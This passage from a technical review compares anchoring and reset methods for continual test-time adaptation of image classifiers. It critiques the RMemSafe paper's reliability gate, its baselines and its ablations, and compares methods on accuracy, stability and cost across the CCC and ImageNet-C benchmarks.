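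Signals that compare the model with its own recent state can fail to reveal a collapse. Label flips increase while a model is collapsing but stop once it assigns every image to the same class, so ABR has to detect the collapse while it is happening. ABR can also respond to rapid, useful adaptation to a new corruption as if it were harmful, and discard more than half the accumulated drift. BEE's loss could miss a collapse that the student and teacher share, because the two networks would still agree. Entropy, which DMSE uses to set the teacher's momentum, is an even worse signal because it falls during a collapse.

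## When the source model fails on the new data

Every anchoring method described so far relies on the source model being worth returning to. Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, object that existing methods never check whether it is. On CCC-Hard, a ResNet-50 source model classifies only about 1.3% of the images correctly, yet ROID and similar methods keep pulling the adapted model toward it at full strength. PeTTA pulls harder as the adapted model's features move away from the source model's. Singh and colleagues call this blind anchoring. Their method, RMemSafe, weakens the anchor when the source model's predictions become uncertain.

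### Bad predictions from useful weights

An anchor keeps the adapted weights near the source weights θ₀, but it doesn't make the model copy the source model's predictions. It helps if weights that work on the new data lie near θ₀, even when θ₀ itself works badly. Low source accuracy therefore doesn't by itself support the objection that the source weights aren't worth returning to. In the single-weight calculation, the harm from an anchor depended on the distance between the source value and the new optimum, not on the source model's accuracy.

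For a ResNet-50, the 1.3% also understates the performance of the model that the anchor pulls toward. ROID takes its normalization statistics from each batch, so fully restoring its scales and shifts to θ₀ would give the batch-statistics model, which did better than the frozen source model on ImageNet-C.

Singh and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a CIFAR-10 classifier until its accuracy on clean images fell from 94.8% to 10.0%, which is chance level for ten classes. They then used this network as the source model for ROID, with added resets, and ran it through 20 rounds of the CIFAR10-C corruptions. It classified 72.7% of the corrupted images correctly, even though both the anchor and the resets kept returning it toward weights that had scored 10%. The noise did not change the stored normalization statistics, so much of the drop to 10% probably came from a mismatch between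 those statistics and the noisy weights. Estimating new statistics from each batch would correct that mismatch.

Full resets on CCC-Hard provide similar evidence, because a reset uses θ₀ only as a starting point. Lim and colleagues compared ETA's accuracy over the ten batches before and after each reset. About 60% of resets raised accuracy, by an average of 4.3 points. The rest lowered it by an average of 11.6 points, and the model then took an average of 214 batches to regain its earlier level. A network that starts at 1.3% accuracy can therefore relearn fairly quickly.

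On this stream, ROID's fixed anchor held up far better than CMF's moving one. This suggests that the source weights are a good place to pull the model toward at every step, which doesn't follow from their being a good starting point. Removing ROID's averaging and changing nothing else would test this directly.

The objection is more convincing against methods that train on the source model's predictions. PeTTA's anchor loss does this, and on CCC-Hard those predictions are nearly always wrong. In Lim and colleagues' runs, PeTTA reached 6.0% accuracy there, about half of ROID's, though the two methods differ in many other ways.

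### A gate that follows the source model's uncertainty

RMemSafe runs the frozen source model on every batch and measures the entropy of its predictions. If the source model gives class c the probability p_c, and there are C classes, then

H = −(1/log C) Σ p_c log p_c and R = max(0, 1 − H)

H is 0 when the source model is certain and 1 when it gives every class the same probability. The reliability R runs the other way, and it multiplies a squared penalty on the drift:

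λR (1 + 2h + D) ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here λ is 2, h is the adapted model's normalized entropy, and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the two models' predictions differ.

On one CCC-Hard stream, H averaged 0.74. With 1,000 classes, a model that divided its probability evenly among 166 of them would be equally uncertain. R stayed between 0.18 and 0.37 and averaged about 0.26, so λR was about 0.53, which is 3.8 times smaller than the original λ of 2.

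The bracketed term offsets part of this reduction. D was roughly 0.4 on that stream, so if h were 0.5, the bracketed term would be 2.4 and the full strength about 1.3. When the source model is confident, the penalty can exceed 2. For example, it is 2.9 when R is 0.9, h is 0.3 and there is no divergence.

R also controls an agreement filter, which reduces the weight of the adaptation loss when the source and adapted models disagree. When R is 1, the weight falls to 0.5 if their predictions have nothing in common. At 0.26, the weight never falls below 0.87, and at 0, the filter has no effect.

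Singh and colleagues prove that in the limit where the source model's predictions are uniform, R is 0, the penalty disappears and the filter lets everything through. What remains is ROID's adaptation loss and a term that discourages sudden changes in the mix of predicted classes, neither of which depends on θ₀. The proof only substitutes R = 0 into the formulas, so it doesn't show that the model adapts well under the remaining loss. Resets still restore source weights whatever the value of R, and even on CCC-Hard, R averages 0.26, some way above 0.

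### Which anchor the baseline used

Singh and colleagues describe ROID's anchor as a squared penalty with a fixed λ of 2. Marsden and colleagues' published version of ROID instead averages the weights with θ₀ after each update and has no such penalty. RMemSafe's settings include a source-averaging momentum of 0.99 "inherited from ROID", and its code extends Marsden and colleagues' public implementation, so the ROID baseline almost certainly used averaging.

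This hardly affects the strength of the baseline's anchor. With a learning rate of 0.00025 and a momentum of 0.9, a constant gradient g eventually moves a weight by 0.0025g per step. Averaging at 0.99 limits the total drift to 99 times that, or 0.2475g, and a penalty with λ = 2 limits it to almost the same amount, 0.25g.

If RMemSafe's code also inherited ROID's weight averaging, the gate did not affect that averaging, and the weights moved 1% of the way back toward θ₀ at every step regardless of R. The gated penalty would then add to ROID's pull instead of replacing it, and RMemSafe would anchor the model more strongly than ROID does, even on CCC-Hard. The published algorithm lists no averaging step. Singh and colleagues plan to release the code if the paper is accepted, which would show whether it includes one.

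Inherited averaging would also explain why λ seems to matter so little. Changing λ by a factor of 16 moved the error on CCC-Hard by at most 0.21 points. Singh and colleagues attribute this to R, which they say narrows the range of λ. But R multiplies every λ by about 0.26, so the largest value is still 16 times the smallest.

### Where the extra accuracy comes from

RMemSafe normally runs with ASR, a partial-reset method from Lim and colleagues. On each batch, ASR averages the raw class scores over the images and converts the result to probabilities. It resets part of the network when these probabilities are more concentrated on a few classes than their running average. The reset covers at least the half of the layers nearest the output, and more when the difference in concentration is larger.

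| Accuracy on CCC (%) | ResNet-50, Easy | ResNet-50, Medium | ResNet-50, Hard | ViT-B-16, Easy | ViT-B-16, Medium | ViT-B-16, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 37.2 | 25.7 | 1.3 | 58.3 | 48.6 | 13.4 |
| ROID | 52.4 | 45.8 | 13.9 | 63.4 | 57.3 | 24.0 |
| RMemSafe | 53.2 | 46.3 | 13.4 | 62.6 | 56.1 | 23.6 |
| ROID with ASR | 53.5 | 47.2 | 15.4 | 63.5 | 58.3 | 16.0 |
| RMemSafe with ASR | 54.7 | 48.4 | 16.2 | 64.0 | 58.3 | 16.8 |

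With ASR, RMemSafe beats ROID by an average of 1.05 points on ResNet-50 and 0.48 on ViT-B-16. It has the lowest error of all the methods tested on eight of nine benchmarks, the exception being CCC-Hard with ViT-B-16. (Two of the nine carry the label CIFAR10-C, but their scores match Lim and colleagues' ImageNet-C results to within about 0.2 points, so the label is probably wrong.)

The gate accounts for very little of this. Singh and colleagues added RMemSafe's parts to ROID with ASR one at a time, on ResNet-50:

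| Part added | Mean CCC accuracy (%) | CCC-Hard accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.73 | 15.44 |
| Gated penalty | 38.73 | 15.44 |
| Limit on changes in the class mix | 38.73 | 15.44 |
| Gated agreement filter | 38.77 | 15.46 |
| Lower learning rate when uncertain | 38.88 | 15.55 |
| Mirror-image averaging | 39.77 | 16.19 |

The two gated parts together add 0.04 points on average and 0.02 on CCC-Hard. Most of the improvement comes from mirror-image averaging, which combines the scores for an image and its horizontal flip when making the final prediction. This averaging changes no weights and would work equally well with an ungated anchor, so a fair comparison would add it to ROID too.

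Singh and colleagues reply that the gated parts should have little effect because the gate is designed to weaken them on hard data. This would be a good reply if the baseline had no anchor. But they object that a full-strength anchor does harm on CCC-Hard, in which case weakening it should raise accuracy. If RMemSafe instead kept ROID's averaging, the experiment never weakened the anchor.

RMemSafe compares less favorably without resets. It is less accurate than plain ROID on seven of the nine benchmarks, including CCC-Hard with both networks, where the gate should help most. If these runs included mirror-image averaging, as the complete method does, the changes to training may have reduced accuracy by more than the table shows.

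### Damaged and misleading source models

Singh and colleagues varied the source model's quality directly by running the noise experiment at target accuracies of 75%, 30% and 12%. They used both shuffled streams and streams where neighbouring images tend to share a class. They measured harm as the rise in error from the best source model to the worst, divided by the 0.63 difference in target accuracy.

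With ASR, ROID's mean error rises from 47.64% with the best source model to 55.78% with the worst, or 12.92 points per unit of source accuracy. The printed 12.92 matches the individual runs. RMemSafe's mean error with ASR rises from 47.41% to 54.61%, or 11.43 points per unit, so its advantage over ROID grows from 0.2 points to 1.2.

The gate probably contributed little to this difference, because it hardly changed. R fell from 0.90 to 0.82 on the shuffled streams and from 0.77 to 0.74 on the others, weakening the penalty by at most a tenth. Mirror-image averaging is an obvious alternative explanation, since RMemSafe gives the flipped image more weight as predictions become less certain. The test didn't include a version that holds R at 1, so it can't separate the two effects.

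Singh and colleagues estimate the gate's share by assuming that R reduces one part of ROID's harm and leaves the rest unchanged. They solve for the two parts using the observed slopes of 12.92 and 11.43. Putting the solution back into the same equations has to return about 11.4, because 11.43 was one of the inputs, but they present the result as a match with the observed value.

A frozen network that uses stored normalization statistics makes the same prediction for an image whatever order the images arrive in, so R should have the same average on both kinds of stream. The gap between 0.90 and 0.77 suggests that the gate's copy of the source model instead estimates its statistics from each batch. If so, the gate measures the uncertainty of a different and probably more accurate model than the one that scored 10%.

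Entropy also can't reveal when the source model is confidently wrong. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 90% and spreads the rest evenly over 999 other classes, R is 0.85 whether the image shows a cat or a dog.

Singh and colleagues simulated a failing source model by scrambling its class labels in a fixed random order. Scrambling leaves the entropy unchanged, so the gate treats the wrong source model the same as the original. On three CCC streams per level, with both methods using ASR, RMemSafe's error was 0.17 points below ROID's on ResNet-50 and 1.14 points above it on ViT-B-16. The scrambling affected only the predictions used by the agreement filter and the divergence D. The penalty still pulled toward the original weights, so the test shows the risk of relying on the source model's predictions but gives little evidence about the effect of a bad θ₀.

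### Conflicting results with a vision transformer

On CCC-Hard with ViT-B-16, Singh and colleagues found that ASR lowers ROID's accuracy from 24.0% to 16.0%, but Lim and colleagues found that it raises accuracy from 14.3% to 28.1%. The table gives the standard deviation across streams in brackets.

| CCC-Hard, ViT-B-16 | Singh and colleagues | Lim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images per stream | about 200,000 | about 7.5 million |
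| Unadapted accuracy (%) | 13.4 (5.8) | 14.8 (0.6) |
| ROID (%) | 24.0 (10.8) | 14.3 (8.2) |
| ROID with full resets (%) | 23.5 (10.6) | 25.7 (1.4) |
| ROID with ASR (%) | 16.0 (16.3) | 28.1 (0.6) |

The length of Singh and colleagues' streams is unclear. They give it as 50,000 images, or 782 batches, but streams that short would end before the first full reset at 1,000 updates, and the resets did change ROID's scores. Their trace of one CCC-Hard stream covers 3,128 batches, or about 200,000 images.

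The images differ as well. A frozen ResNet-50 scores 25.7% on their version of CCC-Medium and 16.9% on Lim and colleagues'. The standard deviation between streams is also larger on Lim and colleagues' version, at 7.4 points compared with 0.2. Singh and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the two papers to differences in storage order and image decoding. Short excerpts could also produce the wide spread, since a few corruptions would dominate each one.

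Stream length can explain the difference in ROID's own scores. The two papers roughly agree on ROID with full resets, which keep drift from building up for more than 1,000 steps however long the stream is. Without resets, ROID does about as well as with them over 3,000 steps, but much worse over 117,000. Drift therefore did little damage for ASR to repair on the short streams.

The poor source model doesn't explain ASR's eight-point drop, although Singh and colleagues argue that resets do harm by returning the model to it. Full resets return every layer to that same source, and they lowered performance by only 0.5 points. Singh and colleagues also acknowledge that ASR helped on ResNet-50, whose source model is far worse.

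A difference in ASR's settings seems a more likely explanation. After each reset, ASR sets its threshold to a starting value and then moves it toward the model's usual concentration. On the scale used for both, an even spread over 1,000 classes scores −6.9 and complete certainty in one class scores 0. Lim and colleagues start the threshold at −6.2 for a ResNet-50 but at +0.7 for ViT-B-16, so the transformer cannot trigger a reset until the threshold has fallen. If the source and adapted models disagree on 80% of images, the threshold takes about 3,500 batches to move halfway to that usual level, which is longer than Singh and colleagues' entire stream. With these settings, ASR should rarely have reset the transformer unless it was already close to collapse.

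The ResNet-50 settings would allow resets almost immediately. Singh and colleagues say only that their reset settings vary by difficulty level, so it is unclear which settings they used. Badly timed resets can greatly reduce ASR's accuracy. When Lim and colleagues replaced ASR's trigger with a fixed interval of 1,000 batches on ResNet-50, accuracy on CCC-Easy fell to 16.0%, compared with 49.9% at an interval of 10,000.

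The ResNet-50 results on CCC-Hard also suggest that the difference between the two papers comes from ASR. Their results for ROID, with or without full resets, are within about two points of each other, but ROID with ASR scores 15.4% in one paper and 22.2% in the other. The shorter streams may account for part of this gap. Lim and colleagues have released their code, so anyone with Singh and colleagues' streams could test both explanations by running the code on those streams with the published transformer settings.

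Chance may also explain some of the differences between methods. Error on individual streams ranged from roughly 58% to 100% in Singh and colleagues' runs. Even the 7.2-point gap between plain ROID and RMemSafe with ASR was not statistically significant over nine streams (p = 0.052).

Singh and colleagues also tried blocking ASR's resets whenever a running average of R falls below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.40, RMemSafe's accuracy on CCC-Hard with ViT-B-16 recovered from 16.8% to 23.6%, the same as with no resets. If R were similarly low on a stream of 7.5 million images, this rule could be harmful because it would block the resets that doubled ROID's accuracy in Lim and colleagues' runs.

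## What stability costs in accuracy on new shifts

The same method can score very differently in two papers, so a comparison of anchors needs runs that share code, networks and streams. Lim and colleagues provide the largest such set, with sixteen methods run on a ResNet-50 in one codebase. The table shows five that cover the main kinds of anchor. The two right-hand columns come from the stream that cycles twenty times through four severe ImageNet-C corruptions.

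| Accuracy (%) | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard | First visit | Twentieth visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| CoTTA (averaged teacher, random restoration) | 17.5 | 9.8 | 1.5 | 18.8 | 37.2 |
| EATA (Fisher penalty) | 49.5 | 39.2 | 0.8 | 31.3 | 36.4 |
| ROID (averaging with θ₀) | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 | 35.3 | 38.0 |
| CMF (averaging with a moving anchor) | 49.3 | 40.6 | 0.9 | 35.1 | 39.4 |
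| PeTTA (variable strength) | 36.9 | 22.6 | 6.0 | 11.9 | 12.4 |

### How to read the visits

Accuracy on the first visit, compared with the unadapted model's 3.1%, is an imperfect measure of plasticity. Each corruption lasts about 78 updates, so a method that learns slowly scores low even if it would eventually do well. Three of the four corruptions are also kinds of noise, so the model has just adapted to Gaussian noise when it reaches shot noise. Some of the gain also involves no learning. On the full ImageNet-C, re-estimating the normalization statistics raises a ResNet-50's accuracy from 18% to about 31% before any gradient step.

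A fall in accuracy between the first visit and the twentieth would suggest instability, while a rise means the model has kept something useful. None of the five methods loses accuracy on this stream, but neither does ETA, which has no anchor. The stream lasts about 6,250 updates, which is probably too short to expose a weak anchor. CCC runs for roughly 117,000 updates, so falling below the unadapted model there is the more serious failure.

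The endpoints also don't always show what happens between them. The next table shows how four methods perform over the repeated corruptions and over a second stream, which cycles through four image styles from ImageNet-D109. PeTTA builds on RoTTA, a teacher–student method.

| Accuracy (%) on visit | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruptions: ROID | 35.3 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 38.1 | 38.0 |
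| Corruptions: CoTTA | 18.8 | 31.4 | 35.5 | 36.6 | 37.2 |
| Corruptions: RoTTA | 12.5 | 20.8 | 21.9 | 19.3 | 13.0 |
| Corruptions: PeTTA | 11.9 | 12.8 | 13.0 | 12.7 | 12.4 |
| Styles: ROID | 46.0 | 46.3 | 46.1 | 46.0 | 46.2 |
| Styles: CoTTA | 41.8 | 46.9 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 40.6 |
| Styles: RoTTA | 39.9 | 44.4 | 43.7 | 42.1 | 34.3 |
| Styles: PeTTA | 39.6 | 43.0 | 43.3 | 43.1 | 42.7 |

### Three ways of paying for stability

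ROID adapts quickly, then barely improves. Its accuracy reaches 37.7% on the second visit to the corruptions and never exceeds 38.5%. Its anchor halves the effect of old weight changes every 69 steps, so the model always depends mainly on recent updates. This makes ROID unlikely to collapse, but it also means that accuracy rises little between the second visit and the eighteenth.

CoTTA's low initial accuracy mostly reflects delay rather than a lack of plasticity. Its final accuracy on the corruptions is about 37.2%, and the gap to that level shrinks by about a third with every visit. If the teacher's momentum is 0.999, as seems likely, averaging alone would close 27% of a gap in the 313 updates that one visit takes, so the slow teacher would account for most of the slow climb. A user who needs good predictions in the first few thousand images still gets lower accuracy because of the delay.

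The delay doesn't keep CoTTA stable over the long run either. On the image styles, CoTTA's accuracy peaks at 46.9% on the fourth visit, slightly above ROID, and drops six points by the twentieth. It scores well below the unadapted model on all nine CCC-Easy and all nine CCC-Medium streams. Its accuracy rises steadily on the repeated corruptions but may eventually fall there too, which only a longer run could show.

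PeTTA's accuracy barely changes over the twenty visits to the corruptions. It and RoTTA both start at about 12%, and this low start probably comes from the components they share, a memory of recent images and slowly averaged normalization statistics. RoTTA then climbs to 21.9% before falling back to 13.0%. PeTTA avoids that decline but also misses the earlier gain, which is nine points at its peak.

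PeTTA's tradeoff is much better on the image styles, where it trails RoTTA by 1.3 points on the fourth visit and leads by 8.4 on the last. This difference between the two repeated streams fits PeTTA's design, which applies its strongest anchor on severe shifts. On CCC-Easy, RoTTA collapses to 2.3%, while PeTTA scores 36.9%.

### Periodic resets as a yardstick

RDumb's full reset every 1,000 steps is a useful test of whether a continuous anchor already limits drift. If it does, a reset should only lower accuracy, because the model has to learn the current conditions again. If resets help, damage was building up despite the anchor. The table shows how accuracy changed when Lim and colleagues added resets to each method.

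| Change from adding full resets (points) | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETA (no anchor) | +6.2 | +20.4 | +9.5 |
| EATA | +0.4 | +0.7 | +10.3 |
| ROID | −0.2 | −0.4 | +2.9 |
| CMF | −0.3 | −0.7 | +14.2 |
| PeTTA | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

On Easy and Medium, resets lower ROID's accuracy on all eighteen streams. The losses are small but very consistent, as one would expect if ROID's anchor were working and resets only interrupted adaptation. On Hard, resets raise its accuracy on all nine streams, increasing the mean from 12.5% to 15.4%.

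In the single-weight calculation, ROID's drift under a steady push reaches 99% of its final value in 459 steps, so a model that never resets should be no worse off after 100,000 steps than after 1,000. But resets help on CCC-Hard, so the calculation must not hold throughout that benchmark. Self-training probably amplifies errors faster than a 1% pull removes them, at least for a while. A reset removes the resulting drift regardless of its size, while a continuous pull can't recover unless the amplification stops.

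The gain also depends on how fast the corruptions change. CCC streams contain 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images at each step along their path. Resets improve ROID on CCC-Hard by an average of 0.7 points on the fastest streams, 3.4 on the middle ones and 4.8 on the slowest. Perhaps errors have more time to compound when each condition lasts longer. The trend is only suggestive, because there are three streams per speed and the gains on the slowest three range from 0.9 to 8.6 points.

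Resets don't help PeTTA because it accumulates little damage for them to repair. Its accuracy on CCC is low for other reasons, which no reset schedule can fix. A method can pass the reset test by adapting very little, so passing doesn't imply high accuracy.

Resets can lower accuracy. Lim and colleagues built a version of one CCC-Hard stream in which each corruption lasts for a random time, and resets lowered ROID's accuracy on it from 16.5% to 16.0%. They blame the fixed reset schedule. But ROID without resets had scored only 9.6% on the original stream, so there may have been less damage for resets to repair on the new one. On the shorter CCC-Hard streams in *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, resets also lowered ROID's accuracy slightly, from 13.9% to 13.2%.

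Resets also make accuracy on the twentieth visit misleading. ROID with resets scores 35.8% there, compared with 38.3% two visits earlier, because its sixth reset falls almost exactly at the start of the last visit. Accuracy drops to about 35% on visits that include a reset and is usually back near 38% by the next visit. A full reset therefore lowers ROID's accuracy by around three points for a few hundred updates, and ETA's by about six.

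Resets can be timed better than at fixed intervals, but a bad trigger is worse than a fixed schedule. On one CCC-Hard stream, ROID scored 11.8% alone and 14.1% with resets every 1,000 steps. It scored 5.3% with a rule from SAR, another adaptation method, that resets the model when predictions become extremely confident. With ASR's resets but none of ASR's other parts, it scored 19.4%. Those resets happen when predictions concentrate on a few classes, and they leave some layers unchanged. Any new anchor should beat both the fixed schedule and ASR's resets.

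### How much of this is the anchor?

The five methods differ in a good deal besides their anchors, and some of the other differences are large enough to reverse the rankings.

Accuracy also depends on the training loss. COME is a loss meant to be more cautious than entropy minimization. When Lim and colleagues added it to ROID, accuracy on CCC-Easy fell from 49.9% to 0.12%, about what guessing among 1,000 classes would give. They attribute COME's poor results to the lack of a mechanism against collapse. But ROID has one, and if the combination kept ROID's weight averaging, as an add-on normally would, the anchor did not prevent the drop. EATA with COME still scored 46.7%, so the failure must come from how COME and ROID interact, and nobody could have predicted its size from the anchor.

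The choice of weights matters too. Kim, Han and Hwang (2026), in *AcTTA*, adapt a network's activation functions, the fixed non-linear steps between its layers, by giving each one an adjustable centre and slopes. On convolutional networks their preferred version leaves γ and β frozen. It uses TENT's entropy loss and has no pull toward the source weights. They ran it through CIFAR100-C without resets and tested each model on clean images along the way:

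| Error (%), CIFAR100-C, WideResNet-40 | Mean over 15 corruptions | Last corruption | Clean images after the first corruption | Clean images after the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch statistics only | 39.6 | 44.0 | 27.7 | 27.5 |
| TENT | 40.9 | 57.3 | 26.7 | 48.4 |
| CoTTA | 38.2 | 39.9 | 34.3 | 34.1 |
| TENT's loss, adapting activations | 34.9 | 39.1 | 28.4 | 28.3 |

Changing which weights adapt prevented most of the damage that an anchor is supposed to prevent, but the result depends on how many activations adapt. In a separate test on the same kind of network, error rose from 34.1% to 45.0% when every activation adapted instead of about half. The stream of fifteen corruptions is also short, and Kim and colleagues report no results on a stream as long as CCC.

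CoTTA's row shows a loss that doesn't appear in the visit figures. Its accuracy on clean images falls by about seven points during the first corruption and barely falls after that. Accumulated drift would make the loss keep growing, as it does for TENT. The loss may occur because CoTTA updates every weight, but the test doesn't isolate that factor.

Methods with the same kind of anchor can differ widely in accuracy. In the runs by Lim and colleagues, Robust Mean Teacher scored 47.2% on CCC-Easy, while CoTTA, which also uses an averaged teacher, scored 17.5%. So CoTTA's failure there can't be attributed to averaged teachers in general. Sample filtering similarly confounds the comparison between EATA and CoTTA. Only pairs such as ETA and EATA, or ROID and CMF, come close to isolating the anchor's effect.

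### Learning rate and batch size

The learning rate alone can make a method look stable or unusable. In tests by Kim and colleagues on CIFAR100-C, TENT with 128 images per batch had 35.3% error at a learning rate of 0.001 and 51.6% at 0.01. With four images per batch, the error was 87.8% at 0.001 and 57.4% at 0.0001. Anchors mostly differ by a few points on the standard streams, and giving one method a better learning rate can easily produce a gap of that size.

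Batch size also changes how many images the anchor's settings cover, because those settings are measured in updates. ROID's half-life of 69 steps covers about 4,400 images at a batch size of 64 and 276 at a batch size of four. RDumb's reset interval shrinks from 64,000 images to 4,000. Smaller batches therefore apply the anchor more often per image, but they also apply the adaptation loss more often, with noisier gradients.

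With small batches, noise seems to outweigh the benefit of adapting. On one CCC-Easy stream, ROID's accuracy falls from 49.0% with batches of 64 to 16.9% with batches of four, half the unadapted model's accuracy. Resets raise it only to 17.9%. Poor normalization statistics must explain part of the drop in a ResNet-50, but they can't explain the results on ViT-B-16, which normalizes each image separately. With four images per batch, Kim and colleagues measured an error of 99.8% on ImageNet-C for both ROID and CMF, compared with 62.1% for the unadapted network. They say each method ran at its best learning rate, but they show only the search for TENT on CIFAR100-C.

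There is a fairly easy remedy for networks without batch normalization. Marsden and colleagues point out that these networks can process images one at a time, add up the gradients, and update the model only after a full batch's worth of images. The update is the same as with a large batch but needs much less memory.

### Do published settings carry over?

No labels are available in deployment, so a method's settings have to work on streams that its designers never saw. Lim and colleagues measured PETAL's accuracy at 37.3% on the long ImageNet-C stream. This almost exactly matches the 62.71% error that Brahma and Rai had reported for ImageNet-C, so the rerun evidently reproduces the method. But PETAL scored only 2.6% on CCC-Easy, and 0.03% on its first visit to the image styles, where guessing among the 109 classes would score about 0.9%. Such a low score that early looks more like the result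 of settings or preparation that don't suit the data than of slow drift.

ROID's settings transfer better, but they fail on ViT-Tiny, a small transformer. ROID scored 0.10% there on CCC-Hard, with or without full resets, and also with ASR. Lim and colleagues attribute this to the network's small capacity. Capacity can't be the whole reason, because ETA scored 2.3% on the same network and 4.5% with resets. Resets every 1,000 steps didn't help ROID, so it must be failing very soon after each one, which points to its learning rate or loss.

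Another worry is that ASR was tuned on the benchmark itself. Lim and colleagues chose its settings using 5% of one of the nine CCC-Hard streams on which they report results, and they describe no such tuning of the older methods for CCC. ASR's advantage doesn't seem to come from fitting that particular stream, since it beats periodic resets on ROID by 6.9 points there and by an average of 6.8 on the other eight. The advantage could still come from fitting the difficulty level, because it is much smaller on CCC-Easy (1.7 points) and CCC-Medium (2.8), which played no part in the tuning.

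### Memory, computation and source data

Anchoring the normalization parameters takes very little extra memory. ROID, CMF and RDumb need the source values of only about 53,000 weights in a ResNet-50. The implementation that Lim and colleagues used instead stores a full second copy of the network, so it holds 51.1 million values compared with ETA's 25.5 million, but the method doesn't require this.

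| | Networks that process each batch | Needed from source-like images before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Full resets | One | Nothing |
| ROID | One | Nothing |
| CMF | One | Nothing |
| EATA | One | An importance for every adapted weight |
| CoTTA | Three | Nothing |
| PeTTA | Three | Feature statistics for every class |

Most of ROID's extra computation comes from its loss, which also processes an altered copy of the selected images. In tests by Lim and colleagues, a batch of 64 took 0.083 seconds with ETA and 0.125 with ROID. Adding full resets didn't change ROID's time, while adding ASR raised it to 0.200. On the small images of CIFAR10-C, with batches of 128, Kim and colleagues measured peak memory of about 4.0 GB for TENT, 9.8 GB for ROID and 10.4 GB for CMF. Maharana and colleagues consider the need to run two networks the most important limitation of teacher–student methods, and CoTTA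 and PeTTA add a third network.

Waiting for a batch can matter more than computation time. Maharana and colleagues note that a car at 60 miles per hour covers roughly 30 metres during a one-second delay. A camera taking 30 frames per second needs over two seconds to fill a batch of 64. A network that uses batch statistics must either wait that long to predict or use a smaller batch, which makes the statistics less reliable. A network with layer normalization doesn't need to wait, and this may be a better reason to choose it than any difference between anchors.

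Access to source images can improve accuracy more than a better anchor does. On the long ImageNet-C stream, Lim and colleagues measured 45.0% accuracy for Robust Mean Teacher when it trained on source images during deployment and 36.9% when it didn't. On the repeated corruptions, both versions started at 27.6%, and by the twentieth visit the version with source images had reached 42.1% and the other 39.8%. Even with source images, Robust Mean Teacher falls short of ROID's 48.6% on the long stream, and privacy or storage limits often prevent keeping those images.

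### Choosing for a given stream

For a short stream of perhaps a thousand updates, fast adaptation matters most. A slow teacher is a poor choice because the stream can end before the teacher catches up. ROID is a good first option with batches of 64 or so. A filter without an anchor, such as ETA, needs less compute and may be good enough if the model restarts afterwards.

EATA, ROID and CMF finish within 1.4 points of one another on CCC-Easy and CCC-Medium, so the choice between them on a long stream of moderate difficulty can rest on practical matters. EATA needs source-like images to compute importance values, but its loss takes less compute. ROID needs only the source weights. Adding full resets to ROID lowers accuracy by 0.2 to 0.4 points, a small drop to accept if the stream might become severe. The drop is slightly larger for CMF, but the resets protect it against a far greater risk.

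CMF builds on earlier visits to the repeated corruptions, but its changes also fade, with a half-life of around 30,000 images by the earlier calculation. At 30 frames per second that is less than 20 minutes, so neither CMF nor ROID would retain much from one snowy week to the next. Keeping separate weights for each condition would in principle preserve what was learned, but adding ReservoirTTA to ROID lowered accuracy on the twentieth visit from 38.0% to 37.1%, perhaps because three of the four corruptions are so alike that separating them only leaves each set of weights fewer images to learn from. ASR's partial resets gave the highest accuracy on this stream, 43.0% with ROID.

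Severe streams need resets. With a ResNet-50 on CCC-Hard, ROID reaches 15.4% accuracy with resets at fixed intervals and 22.2% with ASR, while none of the continuous anchors exceeds 12.5% without resets. Where a larger, slower network is acceptable, switching to ViT-B-16 will improve accuracy more than any choice among these anchors. Even without adaptation, ViT-B-16 beats a ResNet-50 running ROID on all three CCC levels. With ROID and full resets, it reaches 60.6%, 51.7% and 25.7% on those levels.
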